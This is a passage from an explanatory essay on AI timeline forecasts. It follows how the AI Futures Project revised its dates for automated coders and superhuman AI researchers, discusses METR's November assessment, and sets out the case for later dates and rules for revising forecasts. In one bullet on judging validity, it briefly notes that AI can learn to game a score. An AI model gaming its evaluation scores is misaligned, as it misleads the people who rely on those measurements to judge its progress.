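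The estimates for the later gaps were much more speculative. The forecast's median estimate was that people alone would need 19 years to get from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence. Because AI would by then be speeding up research by a factor of hundreds or thousands, the forecast put the arrival of superintelligence in April 2028. The 80% interval for the 95-year estimate ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the arrival date ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

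In December 2025 the group replaced this method with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts coding ability separately from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

### What changed between April 2025 and August 2026

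The group has published new dates several times since *AI 2027*. These are the medians of two of its members:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
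| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of dating AC |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's milestone changed twice as his forecast dates went from 2028 to 2029 and then to 2027, so the column of dates does not show successive revisions of a single forecast.

The scenario's title adds to the confusion, because 2027 was not the group's median even in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and others in the group had later medians. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

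The most likely year can come well before the median. If someone gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 20%, 2029 15% and all later years together 40%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029.

December 2025 brought the largest move towards later dates. To compare the models fairly, AI Futures Project used both to date the old milestone, the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The five years broke down roughly as follows:

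| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiments as an input to research, not only labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new data, which showed time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings had predicted. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model, so the later date was not mainly a sign of disappointing AI progress. The old model did not properly account for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug had made it overestimate how much AI would help along the way.

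In December, the group also changed its main milestone from the superhuman coder to AC, which is easier to reach. Lifland's date moved two years later despite the easier milestone, so his view changed more than the table shows.

The April 2026 revision was mainly a response to new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues had new time horizons for three recent models and METR's revised set of tasks, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He kept the definition of AC the same but lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

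A simple extrapolation shows how much each change could matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year time horizon is 12.3 doublings away, which takes 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts the wait to 43 months. The faster doubling therefore saves 19 months and the lower requirement six. (Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier because his model expects the doublings to speed up.)

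By August the group had become unhappy with relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers. They like the uplift method best. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means that AI is no help at all:

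$$\text{months until AC} = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Here *U* is the uplift and *d* is the number of months that uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2 in August, that *d* was five months and that AC would need an uplift of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

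| Change | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, near the top of what METR measured in a trial | May 2029 |

The finish line matters surprisingly little. The biggest uncertainty is how much AI helps now, which a good experiment could largely settle.

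In the same update, the group began accounting for the time it takes to train a new model with better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also specified that, from August, all the dates were for a world where AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Until then, it had not been clear whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that they did not. This change could explain part of any difference between dates from before and after August.

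The forecasters still disagreed more than their medians show. According to the chart that Lifland and colleagues published in August, Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Brendan Halstead gave it the same chance by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

### The November miss

METR's November assessment implied that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up very unexpected. In August they had judged that the world was moving at only 70–90% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, with uplift well behind most of the other measures, but the November figure was five months ahead of the scenario.

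In August, Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave almost the same date for AC, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. The miss suggests that the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. All three estimates used the same model, so a mistake in how it handles automation would have affected them all.

The group responded by extrapolating several trends without the full model, and by running the model again and keeping only the runs that matched METR's figures:

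| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's share of tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
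| AI Futures Model, only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo gave only even odds of a SAR before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

Most of this change came from new evidence, mainly METR's report. The definitions barely changed, and the group has not yet decided what was wrong with the model.

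The methods in the table are not independent, because several depend on figures from Anthropic, including its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. If those figures are too high, several of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date needs even more caution because it comes from the few runs that sped up early, and the group had built in a link between fast progress in coding and fast progress in taste. Keeping only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, gives a later date.

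METR's range for the total speed-up is so wide that AI's part could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. A forecaster who keeps only the runs at 1.7 is therefore treating a rough estimate as a fact.

The miss is a good reason to doubt the model, but not to discard it. Suppose someone had thought it 80% likely that the model was roughly right, and 20% likely that AI was helping research much more than the model allowed. If the observed speed-up had a 4% chance under the model and a 30% chance under the alternative, the probability that the model is roughly right falls to 35%. But METR's estimate might be too high. If that possibility raises the chance of seeing such a report under the model to 12%, the probability falls only to 62%.

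Mowshowitz, who puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, thinks the move towards earlier dates was right but that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the update was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If he is right, people who changed their minds sharply in November were partly making up for not having listened earlier, and a similar report next year should change their forecasts less.

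### How much one kind of judgement matters

The November forecasts treat research taste as a single skill. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's approach by splitting part of it in two:

- Transfer is judging which results from small experiments will still hold at full scale. A company finds out fairly quickly whether it was right, so it can train AI to do this well.
- Validity is judging whether a better score means a better product or a real discovery. This is much harder to train, because the true result is hard to measure, AI can learn to game the score, and some of the tests have to happen in the outside world.

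In the main version of this model, AI's judgement of transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the rate that the AI Futures Model uses for taste. Its judgement of validity improves by only half a standard deviation. At these rates, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If judgement of validity improves as fast as judgement of transfer, TED-AI arrives in June 2027.

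An AI that started at the median would need to gain about 3.2 standard deviations to match the best of 1,000 researchers. That would take about a year of progress at the 2025 pace at the fast rate, and more than six years at the slow one. The date moves by only 20 months because everything else is speeding up, so those six years of progress take less than six calendar years.

Nobody has measured the validity of either rate. The closest evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results. Each model gets one of eight open-ended research problems and directs a separate coding agent. The agent is the same for every model, so the test measures judgement rather than coding. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. A model that matches the expert score with half the computing power has a compute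 multiplier of two.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Sherburn found no change in the trend for the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months.

Both results can be true because scores tend to level off. Suppose an expert scores 80 after half the computing budget and 84 after all of it. A model that scores 84 at the halfway point has a multiplier of two, yet it might finish with only 85. Which measure matters more depends on whether a company mainly wants to save computing power or to make discoveries that its researchers would never have made.

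The test gives the models their research problems, so it doesn't measure whether they can choose good ones. This makes it better evidence about transfer than about validity. A forecaster could accept all of this evidence and still expect TED-AI in 2029.

### The case for later dates

In the debate that Patel hosted in late November, the economist Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence that was four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't. His median for full automation is 2040.

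Narayanan objects more strongly to extrapolating Anthropic's automation chart. People can delegate a task to AI without automating it. A company can automate many tasks without automating the research process they belong to, and even automating the whole process might not speed up progress. The highest level of automation on the chart was still at 0%.

He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, so the field as a whole won't get more done even though each researcher does.

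This is a strong objection to the late-2027 date in the table, which rests on the assumption that rising automation leads to a SAR. It is weaker against METR's finding, because METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not only at how much work staff delegated. Narayanan could reply that test scores are not real progress, which people can recognise only in hindsight. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he accepts that recursive self-improvement could break the usual pattern of slow change, but argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could accept this argument and still expect a SAR in 2027.

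Takeoff models have also often gotten details wrong. The AI Futures Model left out retraining time until August, and Lifland and colleagues admit they may have missed similar delays, so Lifland sets his own dates later than the model's. He thinks this helped in 2025, when the old model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. The adjustment may have made him too slow in 2026.

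Mistakes in a model can also make its dates too late. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of two older models, Cotra's and Davidson's. The models predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, improvement of 30% a year gives roughly a fourfold gain, while 200% a year gives roughly a 240-fold gain.

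Most of the recent forecasts have also predicted slower progress than occurred, including those of Todd, who scored them. AI company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Adding a few years to a forecast to be safe has therefore not been cautious lately, and the median expert's date of 2050 for AI that beats most professionals deserves at least as much suspicion as 2027. This record doesn't prove that the early dates are right.

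### Rules for revising

When a definition changes, forecasters should keep forecasting the milestone under the old definition alongside the new one. Suppose a forecaster's date for a milestone was March 2030. New evidence moves it to January 2030, and an easier definition then moves it to June 2028. If the forecaster publishes only the last date, the evidence will seem to have moved the forecast by 21 months. Publishing all three dates shows that two of those months came from the evidence and 19 from the new definition.

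A forecaster who changes models can also run the new data through the old and new models and report both results. The AI Futures Project's breakdown of its five-year shift in December 2025 is a good example, and a similar breakdown would have made its August update easier to interpret.

Writing down in advance what would change a forecast makes it much harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would expect AI sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He also thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two.

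A forecaster who already expects to revise in one direction should make that revision now. Kokotajlo wrote in the same update that he had some private information and expected to revise next towards somewhat earlier dates. If he thought his probability of AC by 2028 would probably rise, and the possibility of a fall didn't offset this, his current probability was too low. Small, regular revisions are normal, but a long run of them in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly.

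Forecasters should also score the predictions that have resolved, including those that went badly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each measurable change since the scenario's publication with the predicted change. For example, if a score was predicted to rise from 10 to 50 but rose only to 36, progress was 65% as fast as predicted. The overall result in February was also roughly 65%, and at that pace the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

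The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produced figures between 58% and 66%, but giving each individual prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, but the group had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so part of the rise may have come from scoring a different set of predictions. A fair comparison requires choosing the averaging method before seeing the results and keeping every resolved prediction, including *AI 2027*'s failed prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.
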